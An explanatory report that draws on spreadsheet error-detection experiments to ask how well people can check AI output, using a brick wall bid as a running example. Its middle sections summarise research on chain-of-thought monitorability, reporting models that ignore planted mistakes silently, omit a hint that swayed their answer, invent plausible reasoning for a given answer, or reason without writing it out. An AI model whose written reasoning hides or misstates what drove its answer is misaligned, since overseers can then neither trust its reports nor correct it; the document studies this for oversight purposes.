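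The final meeting also matters less than Fagan thought. Porter and colleagues cite a study of 50 industrial design inspections in which only about 5% of defects were first found at the meeting. In one of their own earlier experiments, the new defects found at meetings were offset by those that individual reviewers had already found but never reported there. Many companies now replace the meeting with software that collects and sorts the reviewers' reports.

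### Confidence and experience

Panko's 60 students were overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet alone. He attributes this to people remembering the errors they catch and having no way to count the ones they miss. A student who found five of the eight errors in 45 minutes could remember those five but didn't know about the other three.

Authors have the same difficulty. In the experiment by Panko and Featherman, 86% of participants made an error. When Panko later asked participants to raise a hand if they thought they were among the 14% who had not, well over half did. Panko also cites Allwood's study of people solving statistics problems, in which many undetected errors had aroused no suspicion. People caught many of their other mistakes only because they made routine checks when nothing seemed wrong.

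A review that finds nothing is easy to misread. Of the 72 wall bids, 38% were wrong, and almost all of those contained just one error. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and raises no false alarms checked 100 such bids, they would pass all 62 correct ones and about 15 of the 38 faulty ones. About one in five of the bids that passed would still be wrong.

In the 1993 experiment by Galletta and colleagues, accountants were better than others at finding accounting errors. People who knew spreadsheets well worked faster but found no more formula errors than novices. Those with both kinds of knowledge found the most errors in the least time. Knowing the subject therefore seems to help people see that a method is wrong, while knowing the software mostly saves time.

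Practice at finding errors may help more than practice at building spreadsheets. *Effects of error factors and prior incremental practice on spreadsheet error detection* (Teo and Lee-Partridge, 2001) found that detection depended on the type of error, how prominent it was and how much practice people had at looking for errors. In Purser and Chadwick's web surveys of professionals and students, experienced users found a much higher share of the errors in faulty spreadsheets. After being taught the different types of error, people found more of the risky practices that had not yet caused a wrong number, but fewer of the errors that had.

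In Myers's 1978 experiment, *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, 59 highly experienced professionals tested a small program by seven methods. Their individual results varied enormously. In the most cost-effective methods, two people tested the program separately and then combined their findings, which is close to what Panko's groups ended up doing.

### Do these experiments represent professional review?

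Powell and colleagues object that most laboratory reviewers had no training in how to look for errors, so their results may be a poor guide to how trained reviewers perform. Panko's students also had only 45 minutes, while Aurigemma and Panko report that in commercial inspections three to five people each spend about 50 hours on average, although the time varies widely. Professional reviewers may know the business and can often ask the spreadsheet's author what a formula is meant to do. These advantages should help them find more errors.

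Other differences favour the students. Their spreadsheets were small and well designed, and their only task was to look for errors. Panko expects detection rates to fall on more complex spreadsheets. Anderson's experienced users did worse than most of the student groups, though on a different set of errors. Few organisations do anything like a commercial inspection. Panko's 2016 review reports that detailed inspection is rare, and that where it happens, one person usually checks a large amount of material quickly.

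The objection is therefore strongest for expensive professional reviews, where reviewers may well find more than 60% of errors. For ordinary checking at work, 60% is more likely to be too high. Reading a long AI output between other tasks is probably closer to ordinary checking, though this is an inference, since none of these experiments used AI output.

Panko's *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* recommends that, in real work, where the total number of errors is unknown, several people inspect the same spreadsheet independently and compare their findings to estimate how many errors remain. One way is to use the overlap between their findings. Suppose one reviewer finds ten errors, another finds eight, and four are the same. The second reviewer has found four of the first one's ten, or 40%. If the second reviewer's eight errors are also 40% of the total, there are 20 errors.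 The two reviewers have found 14 of them, so six remain.

Hard errors also distort this estimate. In the example with four easy and four hard errors, two reviewers would each find about five, and about four of those would be the same. The method would give a total of a little over six, but the true number is eight. The two sets of findings would overlap so much because both reviewers would find the easy errors, and this overlap makes their work look more complete than it is.

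Porter and colleagues considered the method for their study at Lucent but rejected it, partly because the inspectors often found entirely different defects, leaving no overlap to calculate from. They concluded that the most accurate alternative was to follow the code through testing and use and record each new defect as it appeared. That takes until well after the project is finished, and some defects may never be found.

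## What makes a step checkable

The reviewers in these experiments missed about 40% of the errors, even though the spreadsheets were already divided into cells. Dividing work into pieces is therefore not enough for reliable review, and some pieces are much easier to check than others. A step is checkable if it has named inputs, performs one operation, displays its result, and lets a reviewer test that result without redoing the whole task.

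A line can look like a good step but fail to name its inputs. Suppose an AI system's account of the brick bid includes "adding the $480 gives a total of $1,056". The line contains one addition, and its result is visible and correct. But the reader can't tell whether the system added the crew's pay or the cost of the brick, since both are $480. The line needs named inputs, such as "labour cost plus brick cost".

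Now take "three days of eight hours for two people at $10, plus 20% for benefits, comes to $528". Every input has a name and the result is visible, but the line combines five calculations. A reviewer has to do all five to find that the answer should be $576, and the line gives no sign of which one went wrong. (Benefits of 10% would produce $528, but so might other mistakes.)

A plan usually describes steps without showing their results. "Work out the crew's hours, then multiply by the wage" is a sound instruction, but someone who approves it has not checked that the hours came to 48.

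The last condition, a test the reviewer can apply, is the hardest to meet. Suppose the task didn't give the building time, and the system wrote that a crew of two lays 80 cubic feet a day and so needs three days for 240 cubic feet. Anyone can test the division, but testing the figure of 80 takes a source or knowledge of bricklaying. Putting the daily rate on its own line shows reviewers where they need outside help, though it doesn't make the rate checkable.

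"One operation" should mean one thing the reviewer can name, which may involve more than one arithmetic sign. Powell and colleagues give the example of a formula that multiplies last year's sales by one plus the growth rate. It contains an addition, a multiplication and a typed-in constant, yet few spreadsheet users would object to it. Most people also see the volume of the wall, length times height times thickness, as a single idea.

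### The wall bid in one cell and in twenty

Many of Panko's students packed several quantities into one cell, which is called jamming. In Teo and Tan's definition, which Powell and colleagues cite, the quantities also appear nowhere else in the spreadsheet, as when someone types a length, a height and a width straight into a formula for volume. Teo and Tan class jamming as an error even when the number is right, because it is risky.

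Jammed into one cell, the brick bid reads:

`=((3*8*2*10)*1.2+6*20*2*2)*1.3`

In Panko's layout the same bid takes twenty labelled cells, ten for the inputs and ten for the formulas. The two versions give a reviewer very different things to work with:

| What the reviewer wants to know | One jammed cell | Separate labelled cells |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bid pay for two people? | One of three unlabelled 2s | People: 2 |
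| Are benefits 20% of pay? | The reviewer must interpret "1.2" | Rate 20%, pay $480, benefits $96 |
| Is the volume right? | The reviewer must recalculate it | 240 cubic feet, below the three dimensions |
| Does the markup cover all costs? | Depends on the position of a bracket | Markup $316.80, below a total of $1,056 |
| Is the bid right? | The reviewer must redo the calculation | Total plus markup, if both are right |

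Suppose the author misplaces a bracket, so that the 30% markup applies only to the brick. The bid becomes $1,200, which looks reasonable. If the whole calculation is in one cell, a reviewer has to work out what each bracket does to notice the mistake. Separate cells would show a markup of $144 on a total cost of $1,056, and anyone who knows that 30% of $1,000 is $300 can see that $144 is too low.

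The task also asks for a lava rock bid at $3 per cubic foot. The jammed version needs a second long formula that repeats the labour calculation, so somebody has to enter any wage change in two places. With separate cells, both bids use the same labour cost.

Jamming also makes errors harder to explain once someone has found them. Powell and colleagues point out that when a formula with several nested functions gives a wrong result, an auditor can't tell whether its author misunderstood the problem, lacked knowledge of the subject or mistyped something.

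Reviewers still have to read the split version carefully, and they can catch a mistake like the swapped $480 only by opening the formula. Splitting gives them more to test, but only experiments can show whether they then find more errors.

### Explanations, steps, sub-questions and logs

People use "step by step" for several practices that help a reviewer in different ways. One is showing the working, where a model writes an explanation alongside its answer. For the wall bid, this could be a paragraph that goes straight from the crew's hours to the total cost. Such an explanation may be useful, but it might contain no checkable steps.

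Dividing work into steps changes how the work is done. In a spreadsheet, for example, the labour cost gets its own cell, and the total uses that number. A written solution can have the same structure if each line takes its inputs from earlier lines and gives a result.

Giving each sub-question to a separate copy of a model separates the steps further. One copy might receive only the wall's dimensions and a request for its volume, while another receives only the details needed for the labour cost. Neither has the other's answer or the final bid, so neither can adjust its answer to fit. But each copy has only the information in its question. If whoever writes the labour question leaves out the second crew member, the model may answer that question correctly and still give the wrong labour cost for the bid.

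A log records what an agent did, such as opening the task file, writing a formula in a cell and saving the workbook. The software that runs the agent can keep this record, so it doesn't have to come from the model's own account. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A log is strong evidence of the agent's actions, but an entry such as "wrote 25 cells" is no easier to check than the workbook itself and doesn't show why the agent chose those formulas.

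The Excel add-in PISTA combines two of these practices by showing an agent's explanation next to the formula. If the explanation and the formula disagree, the formula determines the number.

### Whether the written steps produced the answer

The main difference between a spreadsheet and a chain of thought is that a spreadsheet calculates its result from the earlier steps, while a model's final answer may or may not depend on the lines above it. If someone changes the crew size in the split wall bid from two to three, the labour cost always rises to $864 and the bid to $1,747.20.

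Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning steps it writes. They took questions that a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They made one step wrong, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school maths problems, 3.9% of the continuations followed the wrong step to a wrong answer, compared with 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

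The two sets of tasks involved different kinds of change, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of change, a wrong number or arithmetic sign, in harder multistep arithmetic, and 64.5% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. The model therefore relied much more on its written steps when the problem was hard for it. When it recovered, it sometimes corrected the planted mistake openly and sometimes continued silently, as if the mistake weren't there. It is unclear how often it did each, because the share that an AI judge classed as silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions.

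Ignoring a planted mistake helps accuracy, but it means that the written steps did not determine the answer. The experiment also tested only whether the written steps affected the answer. Even when they do, they may leave out much of the model's internal computation. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to current leading systems.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how each step affected the final answer without planting errors. They cut a model's solution to a maths problem after each step, had the model finish it 50 times from there, and measured how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if adding it changed that rate by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential for the smallest model they tested.

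The wording of a step can reveal little about how much the step matters. In one example, a geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, this had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. The second time, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Other language models did poorly when asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best one scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

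This result doesn't justify skipping the other 98%. As Du and colleagues explain, a step can be logically necessary and still have no measured effect, because the model would have got it right anyway. If a model always works out 48 crew hours, writing the figure down has no measurable effect, but the bid still depends on that figure. The result is, however, a reason not to read only the steps that sound important.

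Other studies add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours a certain answer, and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers that the hint had influenced. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for the same model in 2025. The rise is not clear evidence of progress, because *Lie to Me* used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed between the studies. Even at the higher rate, the model's reasoning left out the hint in about a quarter of the influenced answers.

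*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the model had a limited budget for writing it. More worryingly, *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in studying the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, found cases where the model made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

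How much this matters to a reviewer depends on whether the written steps are enough to establish the answer. They are enough for the wall bid. If each line is correct, the lines cover the whole task and the last one gives $1,372.80, then the bid is right, however the model arrived at it. A faithful account of a bad calculation would be much less useful. But suppose the model recommends one of three builders and lists price, experience and references as its reasons. All three reasons could be true even if a hint in the request decided the choice, and checking them wouldn't reveal the hint's influence.

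Unfaithful reasoning is also a poor warning sign of a wrong answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between its measures of unfaithfulness and whether answers were correct. However, one of the measures, which concerns the final answer, rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer in every model and dataset tested. Someone who could measure it might learn which answers to check more carefully, but an ordinary reader can't measure it from the text.

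### From sub-questions to training

Decomposition, or splitting a question into sub-questions, was an early attempt to make written reasoning more faithful. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared two forms of it with an ordinary chain of thought. In one, the model wrote and answered all the sub-questions in the same text. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate context. Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning but the least accurate final answers, and the ordinary chain of thought gave the reverse. Decomposition within one text fell between them on both measures.

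That drawback matters because a reviewer gains little from a faithful record of a worse answer. The study tested a single model, now several generations old, on four question-answering tasks. It showed that separating the sub-questions could make a difference, but not how large the difference would be today.

Later work found limits to what prompts can do. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary. The model wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but the paper's measure of how necessary the steps were rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Another prompt told the model to break down the evidence piece by piece. This raised the measure from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. Both tests used only 100 examples of one simple task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, but the second result repeats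 the trade-off from 2023.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) finds that splitting a question into parts helps models admit that they don't know something, but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The paper also reports a check of 120 decompositions by a 72-billion-parameter model, which suggested that large models can write usable sub-questions, while weaker models are less dependable. This gives reviewers the sub-questions to check as well as the replies, because a faulty set can lead to a wrong answer even if each reply is right.

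Some researchers now try to train models to reason more faithfully. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards written reasoning that is informative about the model's output. The extra training improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the team had deliberately made harder to monitor. It also made the reasoning and output more consistent, which would help a reviewer, although consistent reasoning can still be wrong.

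In general, though, models' written reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's better base models can do more reasoning without writing it out, and that some kinds of training give models more control over what they write. The team acknowledges that these measures are indirect, but expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that this was not intentional.

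The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view from its tests of models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Where a task allows it, a reviewer is therefore better off with formulas or code that produce the result than with a written account of the model's thinking.

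### How large a step should be

Steps that are too large hide errors in the same way as jamming. Suppose the brick bid has only four formulas, for labour cost, brick cost, total and bid. If the author forgets the second crew member, the labour cost comes to $288, and a reviewer has to rebuild that figure from the days, hours, wage and benefits to find the mistake. In the ten-formula version, the mistake appears earlier, in a simpler formula, as 24 crew hours instead of 48.

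Splitting a calculation into smaller steps removes some opportunities for error but creates others. Each place where one formula uses another's result is a join, and the reviewer has to check that the formula uses the right result. The four-formula bid has three joins and the ten-formula bid has eleven. The swapped $480 is an error at a join, and it can happen only in the longer version, because the shorter one has no separate cell for pay to pick by mistake.

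Beyond a certain point, splitting a calculation into smaller steps adds work without making anything easier to test. The wall's volume could be calculated in two steps, first 20 × 6 = 120 square feet and then 120 × 2 = 240 cubic feet, but that adds a formula and a join to a calculation that most people could already check at a glance. A builder might be just as comfortable checking the whole labour cost at once, so the right size for a step depends partly on the reviewer.

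Raw AI reasoning is often far too long for this kind of checking. Du and colleagues treated each block of text between blank lines as a step. By this count, small models wrote from dozens to more than 100 steps for a maths problem, and from hundreds to more than 1,000 in a "thinking" mode that reasons at length before answering. At the pace of a careful software inspection, about 100 lines an hour, checking 1,000 steps would take ten hours. Many of the steps would also fail the conditions for a checkable step. "Let me check again", for example, has no inputs and no result. A blank line also need not mark the end of an operation, so a step error rate measured this way would depend heavily on how the model lays out its text.

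A reviewer would usually do better with a short worked solution they can expand where necessary. Gordon and colleagues warned that people may stop using a checking tool if it gives them too much to verify, and suggested showing the work at several levels of detail. Their example, ColDeco, does this with an expandable tree of helper columns. For the wall bid, the top level might show labour, brick, total and bid, with the crew's hours and pay one level down.

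This saves reading, but the reviewer still has to decide what to open. Someone who expands only the figures that look odd would probably investigate a labour cost of $5,760 but might never open one of $528.

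## Whether clearer structure helped spreadsheet reviewers

Clear structure can reduce spreadsheet errors in two ways. Authors may make fewer mistakes when they split a calculation into labelled cells, and reviewers may find more of the mistakes that remain. A count of the errors left after review doesn't separate these effects. Suppose a model contains ten errors on average when authors put a whole calculation in one cell, and seven when they split it. If reviewers find 60% of the errors in both versions, about three remain in the split version and four in the other, even though the structure didn't help reviewers find a larger share.

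Someone checking AI output depends mostly on the second effect, because the AI system is the author. Spreadsheet researchers have looked for both effects and have better evidence for the first.

### One page in five formats

The closest experiment on reviewers is *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues, 1996), in which 113 MBA student volunteers looked for eight errors planted in a one-page spreadsheet. Two groups read it on a screen and two on paper. In each pair, one group could consult the formulas and the other saw only the numbers. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type directly under its value.

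The students found only about half of the errors. Those who could consult the formulas did no better than those who saw only numbers, and the special printout didn't help students find more errors either. Students who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on screen, but took longer.

All five groups reviewed the same calculation, so the experiment tested whether seeing the working helps, not whether splitting it more finely does. It is as if everyone reviewed the wall bid with separate labelled cells, but some people couldn't look at the formulas in them. The result therefore counts against simply showing people more of the working, but we can learn little from it about jamming.

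One possible explanation is that the students didn't use the formulas. A spreadsheet on a screen normally shows only the formula in the selected cell, and some students may not have bothered to select each one. This can't fully explain the result, because the special printout showed every formula, although students could still have skipped the small type. Performance also seemed to vary with the strategy students said they had used, so how they searched may have mattered more than the format.

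Another possibility is that students could find many of the errors from the numbers alone. Students who saw only values and labels found about as many errors as the others. In the wall bid, a reviewer can spot a wrong benefits rate or a markup that is too low without seeing any formulas, but can't spot the swapped $480 that way. If most of the eight errors were visible in the numbers, seeing the formulas would have helped little. Formulas might be more useful in a workbook with thousands of cells, where reviewers can't recalculate every figure.

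This is probably part of the answer, but it doesn't explain why students who had the formulas still missed about half of the errors. Reading the formulas should have given them a second chance to notice mistakes they had overlooked in the numbers, but apparently it seldom did.

The groups were also small. If they were equal in size, each format had about 23 students, and the main comparison was between about 45 students with formulas and 45 without. If students' scores typically varied by 20 percentage points around the average, an experiment of this size would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 12 points, or about one error in eight, and could easily miss a smaller benefit. But it did detect the advantage of paper with groups of similar size, which suggests that seeing the formulas mattered less than reading on paper.

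Paper may have helped because it shows the whole page at once, or because the students spent longer on it. Panko's students also found more errors when they had to keep looking for the full 45 minutes.

The special printout's one apparent benefit was that students who used it marked fewer correct items as wrong. Galletta and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it is more likely to be due to chance than if they had set out to test for it. The effect is still plausible, because a reader who doubts a number can check the formula just below it before marking the number wrong. Fewer false alarms would save time for whoever investigates the marked items, even if reviewers found no more errors.

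These results don't fit well with Panko's advice to use logic inspection, in which reviewers read every formula. He says there is no evidence that looking over the numbers for reasonableness substantially reduces errors. He counts the Galletta experiments as logic inspections, but some of the 113 students had no formulas to inspect, and they did just as well. The detection rate of about 50% is therefore not purely a measure of how well people inspect formulas. The experiment doesn't show that casual checking works, though, because these students were searching a single page for errors, which is more thorough than a quick look for odd figures.

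### Errors in complex formulas

There is some evidence that errors are harder to find in complex formulas. *Investigating Effects of Common Spreadsheet Design Practices on Correctness and Maintainability* (Kulesz and Zitzelsberger, 2012) cites Panko's experiment with 60 students, in which errors in more complex formulas were more likely to remain undetected after the inspection.

This is the best support in the spreadsheet studies for the claim that splitting formulas helps reviewers. But the simple and complex formulas contained different errors, and the errors in the complex ones may have been harder to understand in any form. A reviewer who doesn't know how a loan repayment works will struggle whether the calculation is in one cell or five. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to plant the same error in a single-cell formula and in a version split across several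 cells.

Teo and Lee-Partridge instead studied whether reviewers notice jamming itself. Their two spreadsheets contained both wrong numbers and "qualitative" errors, which are risky practices such as jamming. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that the qualitative errors were much harder for the students to detect. Practice improved the detection of jammed formulas, but less than it improved the detection of logic and omission errors.

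Nobody had taught these students how to look for errors. A student who sees =20*6*2 for the volume of the wall, and 240 as the result, has no wrong figure to report and may not think of the formula as a mistake. The finding probably reflects what people count as an error more than how carefully they read. Even so, it suggests that untrained reviewers will seldom ask an author to split a formula like this, so anyone who wants separate steps should ask for them before the work begins.

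### Telling reviewers what to look for

Teaching people about types of error might help them notice bad structure. Purser and Chadwick (2008), in *Does an awareness of differing types of spreadsheet errors aid end-users*, tried this with two web surveys. The spreadsheets needed only basic calculations, such as the area of a wall and the cost of labour and materials. Each contained seven planted errors, one of each type, and participants had to find the faulty cells and name each error's type.

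Twelve professionals completed the first survey without any guidance. Some then asked for feedback, which explained the planted errors and the classification. Seven of the professionals took the second survey, where the classification came with the spreadsheet. The counts below follow from the percentages that Purser and Chadwick report:

| Planted errors | Found in the first survey | Found in the second survey |
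|---|---|---|
| Quantitative (4) | 30 of 48 (63%) | 12 of 28 (43%) |
| Qualitative (3) | 10 of 36 (28%) | 8 of 21 (38%) |
| All (7) | 40 of 84 (48%) | 20 of 49 (41%) |

The improvement on qualitative errors in the second survey came entirely from two of the three errors, both structural flaws. One was the kind a reviewer can see only by examining a formula, such as a number typed into it. People found the third error, a value or formula that was accurate only for a certain period, less often than in the first survey.

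The seven people found only about two more qualitative errors than the six or so expected at the first survey's rate. The drop in quantitative errors found was larger, from an expected 17 or 18 to 12, but the second spreadsheet was different and may have been harder. Purser and Chadwick also discarded responses from anyone who found no errors, which inflates all the rates. They draw no firm conclusion about whether the guidance helped overall.

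If the pattern is real, people may have focused on the flaws they had just learned about and had less attention left for wrong numbers. A checklist for AI output could have the same effect. Reviewers might catch every line without a named input and still miss that the crew has two members.

Another way to prepare reviewers is to explain the spreadsheet's logic before they start, as Fagan's method does for program code. The audit of 3,856 cells at the telephone company NYNEX began with such an explanation, and its three-person teams could ask the developer questions. No other team audited the same spreadsheet without this help, so it is unknown how many of the errors the explanation helped them find.

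An explanation can also mislead a reviewer. If the author of the wall bid describes the labour cost as three eight-hour days at $10 an hour plus benefits, the reviewer may confirm that the formulas match this description and overlook the mistaken assumption of a one-person crew. It is safer to read the original task first and then compare the author's account with it.

Diagrams show a spreadsheet's structure without relying on the author's description. Powell and colleagues cite experiments in which Davis gave students two kinds of diagram for tracing which cells depend on which. Both were better than having no aid, and one was also better than Excel's built-in tools. Nixon and O'Hara compared five auditing programs, the best of which identified more than 80% of the planted errors. Features that showed the spreadsheet's overall pattern were among the most helpful. But the researchers ran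 the programs themselves and knew where the errors were, so the 80% is weak evidence of what an ordinary reviewer would find.

When Powell and colleagues began auditing working spreadsheets, they planned to follow the chain of cells from the inputs to the final output. Many of the spreadsheets had hundreds of outputs and no single chain, so the auditors switched to software maps of this kind, which show which cells hold labels, numbers or formulas, and which formulas are copies of others. They used the maps to understand the layout and identify risky cells, then read the remaining formulas. The wall bid, with its two short cascades and one bottom line, is much easier to follow than many spreadsheets people use at work.

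### Fewer mistakes by authors

The evidence that structure helps spreadsheet authors is stronger but still limited. *Spreadsheet quality assurance*, a review of the literature up to June 2022, lists relatively more studies on testing and debugging than on specification, modelling and design.

Kruck's 2006 experiment is the most relevant to splitting. Some students received advice on planning and layout, others on keeping formulas simple, and others on testing. The formula advice had four parts, including splitting complex formulas and using only cell references in formulas, so that numbers such as the wage have their own cells. Powell and colleagues report that students without advice made 6.4 errors on average, while those who received one of the three kinds averaged between 4.2 and 4.6.

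That is a reduction of roughly 30%, but we can't attribute all of it to splitting, because no group received that tip alone and the three kinds of advice worked about equally well. Perhaps any sensible advice makes students more careful. The testing advice included checking calculations with a calculator, so it presumably helped students find their own errors rather than prevent them.

An expert also rated Kruck's spreadsheets for ease of use and for how well they separated inputs from outputs. The best-rated spreadsheets averaged four errors and the worst-rated averaged 24. This difference doesn't show that a clean layout prevents errors, because someone who is good with spreadsheets will tend to produce both a clean layout and correct formulas.

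Janvrin and Morrison (1996), in *Factors influencing risks and outcomes in end-user development*, tested a more formal approach in two experiments. Some participants planned their work with data flow diagrams, which show where each piece of information comes from and goes. In the first experiment, after an hour's instruction, participants built a workbook with ten worksheets and 51 formulas linking them. Those who used the diagrams made errors in 7% of the links, compared with 10% for those who worked without a set method.

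The second experiment also counted conceptual errors and oversights. Planning again reduced linking errors but had no effect on the other types, probably because a diagram can help the author remember to connect the labour cost to the total, but not to include a crew member they have forgotten.

This result is useful for decomposition because splitting a calculation creates more joins, which is where linking errors occur. Planning the connections first can offset part of that risk, but the improvement was modest. In a workbook with 51 links, lowering the error rate from 10% to 7% reduces the expected number of errors from about five to between three and four. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting all 51 links right would rise from about 0.5% to 2.5%.

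Lerch recorded people's keystrokes as they wrote formulas and found more mechanical errors when a formula referred to cells in a different row and column from its own. Putting each step close to its inputs might therefore prevent some slips. In a study by Teo and Tan that used a version of the wall problem, constants typed into formulas tended to occur alongside logic errors, possibly because less skilled spreadsheet builders do both.

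Kulesz and Zitzelsberger studied spreadsheets that 18 people built to compare three cars. Each spreadsheet had to combine grades from test reports using weights that a buyer could change. Spreadsheets that followed three common rules were no more likely to give correct results. The rules were to keep constants out of formulas, to keep formulas simple, and to refer only to cells to the left or above.

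With 18 spreadsheets, only a strong relationship would have been detectable, so this result doesn't refute Kruck's finding. The studies also measured different things. Kruck compared the number of errors made by people who had received advice and people who hadn't. Kulesz and Zitzelsberger let people design their spreadsheets as they liked and checked the final grades.

### Changing someone else's spreadsheet

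In the second part of their experiment, Kulesz and Zitzelsberger asked people to modify spreadsheets from the first part. This is closer to reviewing, because it is hard to change a formula safely without understanding it. They chose four spreadsheets with very different designs and gave each to seven people, including its original author. Participants had 55 minutes to add two cars, adjust two of the grades for annual mileage, change the weights so that a particular car won, and highlight the winner.

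Besides the original authors, 24 people worked on spreadsheets they had never seen before. Their results tended to be most accurate when the original spreadsheet was correct and followed the three rules closely. Clear structure may therefore help the next user even if it didn't help the author. But there were only four originals, and they differed in much more than formula length. One may have been easier to modify because of its visual layout.

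Two of the four also contained mistakes from the start. One had a wrong grade typed in, and the other treated two levels of grades as the same. Kulesz and Zitzelsberger decided that the new users couldn't reasonably have noticed these mistakes without the original data sheets, so they adjusted the expected answers. Reviewers can't tell from the formulas that someone copied a number incorrectly, however clear the formulas are.

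Using a spreadsheet doesn't reliably reveal its errors either. Teo and Tan had students build spreadsheets and then change some of the inputs. Only 13 of 70 students corrected any errors, and new mistakes made during the changes increased the total number of errors. A wrong formula usually produces another plausible number when an input changes.

### The comparison still needed

None of the spreadsheet experiments above directly tested whether splitting a calculation helps reviewers. A direct test would randomly assign reviewers a jammed or a split copy of the same calculation, with the same errors in both. In the wall bid, those errors could include a missing crew member and the wrong benefits rate, but not the misplaced bracket or the swapped $480, because each of those can occur in only one version.

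Such an experiment would need more people than Galletta and colleagues had. If reviewers' scores again varied by about 20 percentage points, the experiment would need about 63 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. The experimenter should also record time and false alarms, since a split version has more cells to read and more correct cells that reviewers could wrongly mark as errors.

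Until someone does this, it is reasonable to ask authors to plan and split their calculations, because such advice reduced some of their errors. There is much less reason to expect reviewers to find more errors just because they can see the working. The evidence that authors benefit comes from experiments on people, who forget things and refer to the wrong cell, so the benefit may be smaller or larger for a language model.

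## Experiments in which people see AI reasoning in steps

Most experiments on AI output don't make this comparison either. They show every participant the reasoning in steps and vary how the steps look, so they test the effect of presentation, not of splitting the reasoning into steps. A few come closer by giving intermediate results to only some participants.

### Grade-school maths in four formats

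The clearest improvement comes from Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026). In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, they asked students to check worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four who answered suspiciously fast or slowly. Each of the other 125 saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, all in the same randomly assigned format. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a wrong unit, a missing step or a number that didn't match the problem. With no time limit, students said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

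One group read the steps as plain paragraphs. A second group saw the same steps as highlighted text, one at a time. A third saw them as lines of simple code, and a fourth saw them as a graph, with boxes for the quantities and lines for the operations between them. The last three formats were interactive. They also showed the problem and a summary of its key numbers in a side panel, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

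| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants were significantly more accurate with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, on both measures of accuracy. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three formats, and participants were not significantly faster with any of them than with plain text.

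The first column of results is hard to interpret because nine in ten solutions were wrong. A student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, which is higher than the average score in any format. An interface that only made students more suspicious would therefore have raised their scores.

The averages still put limits on the detection rate. With plain text, an average of 73.5% means that students caught between 71% and 82% of the errors, depending on how many of them recognised the one correct solution. With the graph, they caught between 84% and 95%. The graph group therefore found more errors, but the improvement could be anywhere from 2 to 24 percentage points. The study also provides little evidence about false alarms, since each student judged only one correct solution.

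Suspicion is a weaker explanation for the results on locating errors. A student who always answered "wrong" would still have to pick one of at least four steps, and would guess right no more than about a quarter of the time. The rise from 66.1% to 85.2% is therefore better evidence that the graph helped students follow the reasoning.

The reported statistics also contain a mistake. Zhou and colleagues give the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, for locating the faulty step and for time. Three different sets of measurements would almost never produce identical values, so at least two of these are probably copying errors. The main findings rest on separate figures, which compare each interactive format with plain text. The weakest of these comparisons, for the accuracy of interactive text, is only just significant (p = 0.047).

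No single error type showed a significant difference between formats. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the benefit therefore applies to errors in general, but the study was too small to tell, and the graph could help a lot with some errors and not at all with others. Each student saw one error of each type, so there were about 31 judgements per type in each format. Reliably detecting a rise from 73.5% to 85.6% would take about 170 judgements per type in each format.

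Every group saw steps, so something else about the interactive formats must have helped. The summary of key numbers is more likely to be the main reason than showing one step at a time, because the code format didn't do that and its users did about as well as those with interactive text. In the wall bid, a panel that lists "Crew: 2 people" beside a line multiplying three days by eight hours by $10 would make the missing crew member much easier to notice.

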